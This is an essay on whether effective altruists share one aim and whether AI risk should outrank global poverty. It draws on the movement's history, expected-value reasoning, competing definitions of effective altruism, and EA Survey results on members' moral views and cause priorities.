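# Do effective altruists share one aim, and should AI risk outrank global poverty?

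## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Effective altruism is the effort to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. The movement's own introduction, *What are the best ways to help others?*, describes it as both a research project and a global movement. Its members give away part of their income or choose their careers based on that research. Some pay for malaria prevention in poor countries. Others pay for research on AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The same dollar can't fund both, so members need a way to rank them, and the ranking depends on what they are trying to achieve.

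### How one movement came to fund malaria prevention and AI safety

Effective altruism has no single founder. The philosopher Peter Singer supplied much of the moral argument in a 1972 essay. He argued that most people think they must wade into a pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins a good suit, so they should also give up luxuries to save children dying far away. *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes the organisations that followed decades later. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell to produce the good data on charities that they and a group of finance colleagues had needed to guide their giving but couldn't find. In November 2009, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a substantial share of their income. Ord had calculated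 that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, so if he earned a professor's salary and lived like a student, he could pay to cure about 42,000 people over his life. MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, a careers advice project, in February 2011. The two groups then wanted a shared legal organisation, and 17 people voted on its name, choosing "Centre for Effective Altruism".

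The interest in AI has different origins. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space means that an astronomical number of happy lives will never be lived. Around the same time, a "rationality community" was forming on the blogs Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong. Many of its members worried about AI systems with goals their makers never intended, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on that problem. Many people belonged to both the rationality and effective altruism communities.

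Shared funding linked the two causes more firmly than overlapping friendships did. In 2011 GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partners named their joint project Open Philanthropy in 2014, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to the EA Forum, GiveWell had funded only global health and development until 2014. In January of that year, Karnofsky told Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that his team would soon have briefly investigated all the global catastrophic risks (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation on existential risk*, 2014). By March 2015 the team aimed to be close to one "big bet", a grant of $5 million or more or a full-time hire, within six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Assorted Sunday Links #2* (2015). Grants for AI safety began that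 year.

The funder has since changed its name again. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given over $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz, and listed late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine and the early funding of AI safety among its achievements. It has also set aside $175 million in 2026 for projects that GiveWell recommends. The same two donors therefore fund much of the work on both global poverty and AI risk.

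### The dispute at EA Global in 2015

From 31 July to 2 August 2015, effective altruists held a conference, EA Global, on a Google campus in Mountain View, California. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who shared the movement's aims, attended. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he credited the movement with having already saved lives, but complained that it had once been mostly about global poverty and was now turning to computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees said global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

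*My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints excerpts that give their reasoning. When Matthews pressed the point, they commonly answered that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk beats anything one can do about poverty, because 10^52 future people might otherwise never exist. That number (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) comes from Bostrom and depends on humanity learning both to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. Matthews replied that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything."

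One weekend in Silicon Valley was a poor sample of the movement. The Earthbound Report (2015) pointed out that the Google event was one of three, and that the Melbourne conference gave a whole session to parasitic worms. Even in Mountain View, Jeff Kaufman gave a talk, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), on why effective altruists should put poverty first, though in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022) he was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that members focused on AI were a minority and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible. They added that healthier and better-educated people make societies richer and more peaceful for a long time afterwards, so even someone who cares mostly about the distant future has a reason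 to fight poverty.

Outside critics have continued to object, though with a different complaint. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) called the movement a conservative project that concentrates decisions in a small set of technocrats. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) objects to steering donors towards calculable impacts at all, which she thinks leaves unaddressed the violent history of how some people became rich. Her objection would stand even if every calculation at the conference had been correct, but the attendees' claim is itself a calculation and needs to be checked as one.

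### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second has an expected result of 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 lives, the same as the first. A risk-neutral donor, who values a gamble at this average, would be equally happy to fund either. Many people would prefer the first, because the second has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving nobody.

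The same multiplication gives an event's expected deaths, which are the number of deaths it would cause times its probability. Suppose, for round numbers, that a donor could prevent 200 deaths by spending $1 million on malaria. About 8 billion people are alive, so if spending the money on AI safety instead lowers the probability of extinction by p, it prevents 8 billion × p expected deaths. The two options tie when p is 200 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 40 million. If we replace the 8 billion with Bostrom's 10^52, they tie when p is about 2 in 10^50, which is so small that almost any account of how the money might help would imply a larger reduction. The substitution lowers the required p by a factor of roughly 10^42, and no plausible correction to the malaria figure could offset that.

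Matthews questioned the value of p. He argued that nobody can tell whether $1,000 to MIRI cuts the risk by something like 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by a number dozens of zeros smaller, which would make it useless. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that the smaller number, which he counted as 10^-66, is not a believable probability for anything. For comparison, he combined the odds of one researcher experiencing a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bomb, a tied election and two lottery wins, and got about 10^-65. He is right about that number, and this weakens Matthews's argument, because with 10^52 lives at stake, any believable p gives the donation a very high expected value. But the reply leaves open whether 10^52 belongs in the calculation, and whether anyone should act on chances as small as 10^-17.

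Alexander conceded that the argument from tiny probabilities is philosophically shaky, but said that people working on AI risk seldom use it. MIRI likewise said that it is a misconception to class AI as a low-probability catastrophe. Yet Karnofsky (2016), recalling his earlier doubts about MIRI, wrote that most of the supporters he met had argued mainly from an "infinitesimal chance of success", which fits what Matthews heard. MIRI's own case was probably better than the one many of its supporters were making at conferences.

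If MIRI is right that the danger is substantial, the donor may not need to count the 10^52 future lives. Her $1 million could reduce the risk by at least the 1 in 40 million needed when counting only people now alive. But a high probability of catastrophe doesn't guarantee that, because $1 million may do little to prevent even a likely disaster.

### Three aims that people run together

So far this report has counted lives saved, which means choosing one goal over others. In an interview with the Center for Global Development, MacAskill mentioned two goals, "reducing suffering or reducing early death in general", and effective altruists discuss at least three.

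A person may want to prevent deaths, counting each death equally, or to add years of good life to people who exist. Under the second aim, saving a child usually counts for more than saving an 85-year-old. Health economists measure these years with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. In an argument from 80,000 Hours that Alexander retells, an average doctor adds about 4 QALYs a year by treating patients, while donating a tenth of her salary, about $15,000, to a good charity might add 300.

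The most demanding aim is to maximise total wellbeing. Total utilitarianism treats this as the whole of ethics. On this view, the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of lifetime wellbeing across all past, present and future people, including people whose existence depends on the act. Creating a happy person increases the total. So does making a living person happier without lengthening her life, a benefit the first aim ignores.

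The three lead to different choices in a simple invented case, where three programmes cost the same. Programme A saves ten people in their eighties, who each live 5 more good years. Programme B saves five young children, who each live 60 more good years. Programme C pays for fertility treatment, and six children are born who would not otherwise have existed, each with 70 good years ahead. A good year counts as one unit of wellbeing, and the case leaves out the effects on everyone else.

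| | Deaths prevented | Good years added for people who already exist | Total wellbeing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten people in their eighties | **10** | 50 | 50 |
| B: five young children | 5 | **300** | 300 |
| C: six additional births | 0 | 0 | **420** |

Someone who counts deaths picks A, someone who counts years for existing people picks B, and a total utilitarian picks C. All three have calculated correctly, and all three could say they are doing the most good.

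Extinction is bad by all of these measures because it would kill 8 billion people and take away all their remaining years. Only the third column also counts the lives that would never begin, so the 10^52 enters only there. An effective altruist who wants to prevent deaths and one who wants to maximise total wellbeing can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree enormously about how much a small reduction in the risk is worth.

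Maximizing expected value is a separate commitment from any of the aims. One can apply it to deaths, QALYs or total wellbeing, and a total utilitarian about outcomes can still refuse to stake everything on a small chance of success.

### What the ranking ranks

Whether AI risk should outrank global poverty depends on where a donor's next dollar, or the next year of someone's career, would achieve more. That may not be the worse of the two problems. Economists call this the marginal use of a resource, meaning what one more unit achieves given what others already contribute.

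How much good an extra donation can do depends on a problem's existing funding as well as its size, as lead poisoning shows. Around 1 million deaths a year are attributable to it, which Coefficient Giving compares to the toll of malaria or tuberculosis. Before the funder and its partners launched a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on lead, less than 1% of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis. An extra $1 million would have raised spending on lead by 7 to 10%, and spending on malaria by at most a tenth of a percent. If donors fund the cheapest opportunities first, more of those probably remain where less has been spent. Coefficient Giving therefore compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it attracts) and tractability (how much further progress funding can buy). It tries to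 put its global health grants into common terms, but for goals such as lowering the probability of a catastrophe, it finds formal estimates for individual grants less informative and relies more on judgement.

The best use of an extra dollar or worker depends on where other people's money and work are going. When a reader objected that a world of hedge fund managers would have no doctors, Alexander agreed, and said that the advice to earn and donate holds only while few people follow it. A commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism reply made a similar point about AI, saying that many people who wouldn't give their own next dollar to an AI charity would still want some money to go there if they were dividing up all the funding in the world. The EA Forum history notes that AI safety, compared with global development, had small funding gaps and a large need for skilled people, so one person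 could sensibly donate to malaria prevention and work on AI.

### The decisions, in order

To decide whether the next $1 million or year of work should go to AI risk or global poverty, someone has to answer the questions below. The earlier answers change what the later ones mean.

1. What is the aim: fewer deaths, more years of good life, more total wellbeing, or something looser? Anyone who pools money with other effective altruists also needs to know whether they share it.
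2. What is preventing a death worth against other benefits, such as a year of doubled income for a poor family, and does the age of the person matter?
3. How many deaths does the money prevent in each cause, counting only people now alive?
4. Do people who will exist only if humanity survives count, and if so, for as much as the living?
5. If they count, how many of them is it reasonable to expect, and how small a probability should a donor be willing to act on?
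6. Is it right to add up benefits to different people at all, so that a sliver of safety for billions can outweigh the rescue of one child?
7. How should the money be divided when people who have worked through all of this still disagree?

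## State the aim: what the definitions of effective altruism commit people to

Effective altruists at the 2015 conference disagreed about whether AI risk or global poverty should come first. William MacAskill led the writing of the definition that most of the movement's leaders have endorsed, and he worded it so that people with very different moral views could accept it. Because accepting it did not mean accepting a single aim, neither side could easily use it to show that the other had misunderstood the movement.

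### MacAskill's definition, clause by clause

The people who chose the name "effective altruism" in 2011 gave it no official definition, and members later defined it in different ways. Peter Singer wrote that a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can, which makes effective altruism a claim about how everyone should live. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) describes it instead as two projects. The intellectual project is to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, "tentatively understanding 'the good' in impartial welfarist terms". The practical project is to use the findings to try to improve the world. MacAskill compares writing the definition to engineering. He wanted a concept that matched what effective altruists already did and that people with many moral views could use, and was not reporting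 a discovery about morality.

The words "with a given unit of resources" limit the maximising clause to getting better results from what a person already gives. The clause doesn't cover doing more good by giving more. So the definition includes someone who gives $100 a year to the best charity she can find, but not someone who gives $100,000 to the first charity that asks.

MacAskill takes the evidence clause to include theoretical models and careful argument as well as experiments, which makes it broader than critics often assume. He gives the example of the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, which no randomised trial could measure. A donor therefore can't rule out AI risk just because nobody has run a trial on it.

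Under MacAskill's impartiality condition, two possible worlds with the same finite set of people are equally good if we can pair each person in one with a person in the other who has the same wellbeing. Pummer and MacAskill (2019) give an example in their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*. A world in which Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100 is as good as one in which Chloe has 1, Anya 10 and Basilio 100. A donor who accepts this condition can't count her compatriots for more than foreigners. She may still give extra weight to helping Anya in the first world, provided she would do the same for anyone else with only 1 unit.

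The condition compares only worlds with the same people in them. It therefore has no bearing on how much worse human extinction from AI would make things, because extinction is the difference between a future with billions more people and one with none. MacAskill left this question open on purpose. The Centre for Effective Altruism's shorter public definition refers to "benefiting others", and he notes that, read literally, it would exclude people who think that creating a good life does good without benefiting the person created. His longer version refers to "the good", so it does not exclude them.

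"Welfarist" means that only wellbeing counts as good, so the definition excludes preserving a species or a painting for its own sake. MacAskill calls this a working assumption, which he would drop if the movement became convinced that the best way to do good was to promote something else. He didn't allow every view of the good because white supremacists could then count as effective altruists, and he didn't require one exact theory, such as total utilitarianism with pleasure as the sole good, because the movement's members disagree about such theories. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5% wanted impartiality and welfarism in the definition and 25% didn't.

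The leaders were much surer that the definition should leave out duty. Eighty per cent opposed any statement about how much people must sacrifice, and 12.5% favoured one. MacAskill also left out the weaker rule that people who do give must give where it does the most good, because he thinks people can reasonably believe it is permissible to do some good but less than they could have.

The definition had to treat rights more carefully. Two years earlier, MacAskill wrote in *Effective Altruism*, an introduction to a journal issue, that effective altruism doesn't claim that people may violate side-constraints for the greater good. Side-constraints are limits on how one may pursue a good result, such as rules against stealing and killing. But declining to say that an act is allowed is weaker than forbidding it. Someone who always did the most good might sometimes have to lie or steal, and Pummer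 and MacAskill saw that a "perfect" effective altruist would be free to do so unless the definition ruled it out. They added the words "without violating constraints" to their own definition.

### How much of utilitarianism remains

| | Total utilitarianism | MacAskill's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Everyone's wellbeing counts equally | The same, as a working assumption |
| Maximising | With everything one has | With the resources one has set aside for doing good |
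| Welfare as the only good | Yes | A working assumption; members may also value other things |
| Obligation | A duty to do the most good, whatever it costs the giver | No claim |
| Side-constraints | None | No permission to violate them; Pummer and MacAskill add an explicit ban |
| Value of creating happy people | Each adds to the total | No position |

Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, lists four things the two have in common: welfarism, impartiality, maximisation and aggregation (adding up benefits to different people). The last is doubtful, because Pummer and MacAskill commit effective altruists only to a limited form of it, on which helping more people is better when all else is equal. They point out that if curing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units of wellbeing and preventing a death is worth 1,000, simple addition favours curing 200,001 headaches over saving two lives. Many people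 reject that conclusion, and effective altruists can too.

For Sebo, the larger difference is that utilitarianism is a theory of what makes acts right, while effective altruism is an activity that people can take up as much or as little as they like. This helps with the complaint that utilitarianism asks too much, but it may worsen the complaint that we know too little about the effects of our acts. A moral theory could be correct even if nobody knew enough to apply it, but a project that nobody can carry out has little point. Pummer and MacAskill answer that effects nobody can foresee give us no more reason to do one thing than another, so donors can go by the effects they can foresee. That answer is fair for bed nets, but the difficulty with an AI safety grant is often that people can foresee several effects and disagree about which is most likely.

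Richard Yetter Chappell's *Is Effective Altruism "Inherently Utilitarian"?* (2021) gives the clearest case that effective altruism isn't utilitarian. It responds to the Blog of the APA's *Is Effective Altruism Inherently Utilitarian?* (2021), which stressed that effective altruism and utilitarianism are both impartial. Utilitarians, he writes, hold that people should do whatever maximises the good, whatever harm it involves and however much they must sacrifice. Effective altruists need only agree that whatever time and money they have set aside for benevolence should go where it does the most good. Someone who believes in strict duties not to lie or kill can agree to that and keep those beliefs.

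A commenter replied that this makes effective altruism undemanding, because even an egoist who sets aside nothing could accept it. Chappell answered that effective altruists also tend to say people should give a non-trivial share, and that every plausible moral view implies the same. Another reader worried that the principle would condemn a gift to an orchestra but not a steak dinner that costs the same. Chappell replied that people can pay for the orchestra gift with money they would have spent on dinners, as long as it doesn't replace their effective donations.

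Chappell is right that most objections to utilitarianism concern harm and sacrifice, but neither matters much to the choice between AI risk and global poverty. Handing out bed nets violates nobody's rights, paying for safety research normally doesn't either, and our donor has already decided to give away her $1 million. She needs to know what "the most good" means, and effective altruists and utilitarians overlap most on that question.

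### Whether practice is more utilitarian than the definition

In *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, the blogger ozymandias (2025) argues that effective altruism is in practice a form of consequentialism, the view that acts are good mainly because of their effects. Most effective altruists believe it is wrong to murder innocent people even if the results would be good, but this belief has little effect on their decisions because GiveWell has never had to consider recommending a charity that murders people. On this account, effective altruists have the same concern for others as nearly everyone else, but they don't balance it against loyalty, authority or purity. They aren't necessarily utilitarians, and ozymandias says that MacAskill and Toby Ord don't call themselves that.

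Other descriptions from inside the movement also go further than MacAskill's. The EA Forum post *Clarifying the core of effective altruism* adopts his account of the good but calls it odd to leave out any claim about what people should do, since a shared belief that morality is important distinguishes the movement in practice. Another post, *What is effective altruism*, includes the view that future people are as important as present people, but admits this is hard to justify philosophically. Over half of the members who answered a 2017 survey said they leaned towards utilitarianism.

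A newcomer will meet a lot of utilitarian reasoning, but she needn't accept it to use the results. Pummer and MacAskill base their positive case on what they call a minimal view, which holds that we have reason to benefit others regardless of race or nationality, and stronger reason when the benefit is greater, other things being equal. Many moral theories are compatible with this view. Singer's argument about the drowning child doesn't depend on utilitarianism either. As ozymandias notes, even someone who would rather spend most of her money on her own children can use GiveWell's research to decide where to give a spare $100.

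People with almost any view about ethics can accept GiveWell's estimate of what it costs to prevent a child's death. The conference attendees' case for AI risk is harder for non-utilitarians to use, because many of them would not count people who may never exist or act on tiny probabilities.

### What a broad definition costs

A definition that excludes few people helps a movement grow. Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, agrees, but thinks that too broad a definition also makes it harder for members to defend controversial claims in public. It makes cooperation harder too, because members disagree about values as well as methods, and they risk holding inconsistent views.

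His main example of a poor fit is obligation. Effective altruists criticise rich people who spend everything on luxuries, and donors who support opera houses when the same money could do far more elsewhere. If giving is optional, it is unclear what those people have done wrong. The philosopher Theron Pummer, MacAskill's co-author on the encyclopedia entry, had earlier suggested that perhaps nobody has to give, but anyone who does must choose the more effective charity if doing so is no greater sacrifice for her. Berkey replies that if I may keep my money to improve my golf game, because giving up golf is a sacrifice, then I may also send it to a charity I especially love, because giving that up is a sacrifice too. Pummer's rule would then apply only to donors who don't care which charity they support, such as someone who responded to a well-made television advert.

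Berkey concludes that effective altruists must accept that people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to act, that everyone's needs matter equally wherever they live, that we should decide how to help on the basis of evidence, and that well-off people have a duty to give something. He thinks this giving must be a real sacrifice, so a multimillionaire who carefully gives away a tenth of one per cent of her income doesn't qualify as an effective altruist.

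Berkey has the stronger argument about obligation, at least against members who want to criticize opera donors while calling generosity optional. MacAskill's definition stays consistent only if those members admit they are expressing their own moral views. But a duty to give determines how much a donor owes, not which cause should get it. The other drawback of Berkey's position, deeper disagreement among members, matters more for choosing between AI and poverty. Better data can help resolve a disagreement about the cost of preventing a malaria death, but not one about whether it matters that more people come to exist.

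### Whether a ranking survives the concessions

In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim identifies three concessions that effective altruists have made to their critics: people may start from different moral views, support different causes that promote different values, and use different methods to judge what works. Lim argues that anyone who makes these concessions can no longer criticise other people's charities in the usual way.

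Effective altruists usually compare charities by cost. Training one guide dog in a rich country takes about $40,000 to $50,000, while $20 to $100 can prevent someone in a poor country from developing trachoma, a disease that causes blindness. Singer and MacAskill have both used guide dogs as an example of money spent less well. Lim replies that the donor may want her own society to include disabled people and treat them fairly, rather than to minimise blindness. Effective altruists can tell her that trachoma charities promote wellbeing more cheaply, but she can agree and keep paying for guide dogs. They can properly object only if another charity in the same society does the same work more effectively.

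Lim's argument works against a version of effective altruism with no account of the good, but less well against MacAskill's, which tentatively includes one. If the good is everyone's wellbeing, counted impartially, the comparison between guide dogs and trachoma holds. The donor who cares about fairness in her own country is free to pursue it, but that is a different project.

The comparison between AI risk and global poverty is harder to settle. Two donors can agree that only wellbeing counts and that everyone's counts equally, but still disagree about whether preventing extinction does good by allowing new people to exist. Freedom of method also makes the comparison harder, since evaluators can use trials for bed nets but need judgement for AI risk. Lim also points out that nobody can trace all the later effects of an intervention, so evaluators must decide which ones to include and when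 to stop. If they stop after ten years, they leave out nearly everything that makes extinction distinctive.

A ranking can still be defended if the person making it states her assumptions. A critic can check the claim that AI risk comes first if total utilitarianism is true and this grant lowers the risk by at least a given amount, but not the claim that effective altruists should put AI risk first, because it omits those conditions.

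### What the definition implies for AI risk and poverty

The definition rules out some ways of choosing a cause. A donor can't choose malaria because she once worked in Malawi, or AI because she works in software, unless that experience lets her do more good on that problem. MacAskill calls this cause-neutrality, meaning openness in principle to any problem. The donor also can't count a child in Malawi for less than one in California. Berkey thinks the core commitments he attributes to effective altruism push her to give equal weight to people who will be born whatever she does, so a disaster that would harm the next generation counts fully even if nobody alive today would suffer from it.

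The ranking of the two causes can also depend on how a donor values future people. In the earlier example, $1 million spent on malaria prevents 200 deaths. Suppose the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in a billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. One donor holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. She counts the 8 billion people now alive, finds that the AI grant prevents 8 expected deaths, and prefers the malaria grant by 25 to 1. Another donor is a total utilitarian. Pummer and MacAskill mention that Earth could host around 10^16 people over the next billion years. If he accepts that number and values a new life as much as a saved one, the AI grant is worth 10 million lives in expectation, and he prefers it by 50,000 to 1.

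Both donors are risk-neutral, have used the same evidence, and are impartial, maximising and welfarist in MacAskill's sense. They would both choose AI if the grant lowered the risk by more than 1 in 40 million, and malaria if it lowered the risk by less than 1 in 50 trillion. Between those figures, they would disagree. Other members might reject both calculations because they distrust long odds or, like contractualists, won't add up tiny benefits to different people.

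Pummer and MacAskill accept this. They write that effective altruism does not presuppose any answers about expected value, aggregation or the weight of possible future people, and that finding the best answers is part of the project. Berkey, who wanted a stricter definition than theirs, reaches the same conclusion. He writes that an effective altruist can consistently think either that reducing existential risk is the most important use of resources, or that there is no reason to fund it rather than the fight against poverty. A donor who wants to rank the two causes therefore has to add her own view about future people and low probabilities.

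## Check who shares the aim: what surveys of effective altruists show

MacAskill's definition leaves members free to disagree about future people and small chances of success. The main attempt to find out whether they do is the EA Survey, which began in 2014. According to the EA Forum's page on the *Effective Altruism Survey*, it started as a project of Rethink Charity, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. In 2019, 2,987 people took part. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* uses the 2,513 valid responses from people who broadly accepted the movement's ideas and said they could "however loosely" be called effective altruists.

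### How many members are utilitarians

In 2015, 56% of respondents described their moral view as utilitarian and 13% chose another kind of consequentialism. Only 5% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 3% chose deontology, which starts from duties. Another 22% had no opinion or didn't know the terms. Gertsch, who wrote up the 2017 survey, found that the answers had barely changed. In 2019, Rethink Charity reported that 80.7% of respondents were consequentialists, mainly utilitarians.

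A large majority of the members who hold a moral theory hold a consequentialist one, but it is unclear whether that majority has grown. The reported share of consequentialists rose from 69% in 2015 to 81% in 2019, while the number of answers respondents could choose from fell from five to four. If the missing answer was "no opinion", the 2015 figures should also leave out the people who chose it. Consequentialists would then have made up 69 of the remaining 77 points in 2015, or about 90%, and their share would have fallen by 2019.

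That still doesn't tell a donor which aim effective altruists share. In the earlier example of three programmes, each one's supporters were judging by results, so all of them could tick "consequentialist". Even "utilitarian" covers both people who add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and people who care mainly about reducing suffering. When a reader asked how Rethink Charity defined the labels, it replied that it couldn't speak for what respondents had meant by them. Another reader remembered the questionnaire asking utilitarians which kind they were, but the write-up doesn't include the answers.

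The surveys also don't reliably show whether members accept Berkey's duty to give. Fewer people saw effective altruism purely as an obligation in 2017 than in 2015, but the 2017 survey added "moral duty" as an option. Several readers told Gertsch that they couldn't see how a moral duty differed from an obligation.

### Impartial help and harm for the greater good

Psychologists can measure moral views more finely with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale than with a list of labels. The scale gives people separate scores for two parts of utilitarian thinking. Impartial beneficence is the belief that we should do the most good wherever people need it most, whether they are relatives or strangers. Instrumental harm is the belief that harming a few people is acceptable if it produces a greater good for many. Someone can easily hold the first belief without the second. For example, a woman who gives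 her kidney to a stranger may be horrified by the idea of taking one from someone who refuses.

In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public with similar demographics. The effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence, followed by the organ donors and then the public.

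The two groups of altruists differed on instrumental harm. Effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the organ donors. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average effective altruist is more accepting of instrumental harm than about 83% of the public and 88% of the donors. Members seem readier than most people to make exceptions to constraints, even though Pummer and MacAskill's definition of effective altruism forbids violating them.

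This evidence should be treated with caution. Law and colleagues didn't preregister a prediction about instrumental harm or test whether anyone would act on such a belief. They suggest that some respondents may have been signalling that they are consequentialists. Their sample is also small and unusual. They recruited effective altruists through channels such as the EA Forum, a Giving What We Can chat group and Peter Singer's Twitter account, then excluded 87 of the 206 who finished the questionnaire for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address. Most of the remaining effective altruists were men and most of the organ donors were women, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

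The study also included broader questionnaires about moral values, and the results fit ozymandias's description of the movement rather well. Effective altruists cared about preventing harm as much as the public did, but gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity. They also expressed less moral concern for friends and family than either of the other groups. On a separate questionnaire, however, their loyalty to their wider group was about the same as the public's.

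Impartial beneficence matters more than instrumental harm when choosing between AI risk and global poverty, since neither cause normally requires a donor to hurt anyone. The impartial beneficence scale measures how far people will go to help others, whoever those others are, but not whether they think the world improves when more happy people are born. The two donors at the end of the last section, who differed by a factor of more than a million over the same AI grant, could therefore both get the highest possible score.

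### What members think about the future and about risk

In 2022, Rethink Priorities examined the disagreement more directly by adding questions about a set of particular ideas to the EA Survey. Elsey and Moss (2024) reported the answers in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*.

| Idea | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I'm comfortable supporting work with a low probability of a high impact | 66% | 19% |
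| Ants are more than 10% likely to have experiences such as pain | 56% | 17% |
| Our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if that makes it likelier that I achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds | 27% | 43% |
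| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

Answers about the long-term future peaked at "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree", with fewer people in the middle. The average answer is therefore close to neutral, though few members hold that view. This result is the closest the surveys come to directly measuring the split at the 2015 conference, and it shows two sizeable camps within the movement.

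Someone's camp is only a rough guide to their moral views. The statement is a version of strong longtermism, so a person who thinks future generations matter a great deal, but no more than people alive today, should disagree with it. Someone could agree with it without being a total utilitarian. They might want to spare our descendants a permanent dictatorship but not care how many descendants there are.

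The answers to the two questions about risk imply that at least 29% of respondents were comfortable with long shots but did not endorse risk neutrality. This position is coherent. Such a person might fund a programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 people, but only if the certain alternative would save clearly fewer than ten. The attendees who argued with Matthews from tiny probabilities needed to assume risk neutrality, which only a minority of members say they endorse.

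These views look stable. When Rethink Priorities repeated the questions in 2024, average agreement with longtermism and with deferring to experts had fallen, and agreement about ants and digital minds had risen, each by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

None of the published survey statements covers whether creating a happy person is good in itself, or how preventing a death compares in value with doubling a poor family's income for a year. In *EA community values and attitudes survey polls*, an EA Forum contributor looked for questions on how members feel about inequality and what they count as good, but found none, though there were two about risk. Nobody can therefore say how many effective altruists are total utilitarians in the sense that matters here. Asking members to choose between saving ten people in their eighties, saving five children and adding six births would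 reveal more about this than their moral labels do.

### Which causes members put first

In a 2024 survey, about 1,850 effective altruists rated causes on a scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21%, and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) for 15%. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, 2026) reports that around 70% rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and around 70% did the same for global health and poverty. At least 40% must therefore have rated both that highly.

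Ratings like these let a respondent call two causes the top priority, so the result may change when she has to choose one. In 2019, global poverty received more top ratings than any other single cause. But Rethink Charity also made respondents pick one of five broad areas, and 40.8% picked the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than picked any other area. This option combined people who had been divided among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Either side of the dispute could therefore quote the 2019 survey accurately and claim to be the largest group.

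Asking people to divide a budget avoids some of this. Elsey and Moss report a supplementary survey of roughly 600 people, conducted in the winter of 2023–24. The table shows how, on average, they wanted the movement's resources divided. The last column applies their percentages to $1 million.

| Cause | Average share | Out of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% | $297,000 |
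| AI risk | 23.2% | $232,000 |
| Farmed animals | 18.7% | $187,000 |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% | $160,000 |
| Wild animals | 5.1% | $51,000 |
| Other causes | 7.3% | $73,000 |

This allocation gives less to global health and more to AI than estimated actual spending in 2019, but a group of the movement's leaders wanted an even larger shift away from global health and toward AI that year.

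The 2024 survey used broader categories. The average respondent gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals, and 10.0% to anything else. These averages add up to about 106%, so they are rough. As in the earlier survey, neither AI nor poverty came close to consensus support as the sole priority.

Hardly anyone wants to drop either cause. Elsey and Moss estimated that around half of members would give global health the largest or joint-largest share of the budget, while 37% would do so for AI risk. For each cause, at most around 10% would give it nothing. If several people at the 2015 conference really thought of global poverty as a rounding error, their view was not typical of survey respondents.

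All these budget questions are about how to divide the movement's total resources, not where a donor should give her next dollar. Someone who thinks AI risk should get 23% of the total, but believes it already gets 30%, should give her own money to other causes.

### Involvement, and the change since 2015

Highly engaged effective altruists favor longtermist causes more than less engaged ones do. In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of the budget to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. Elsey and Moss found a sharper contrast in 2022, when they looked at which causes each person rated highest. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to "neartermist" ones such as global poverty and mental health. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%.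 Moss and Schmiess also found that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement in 2020.

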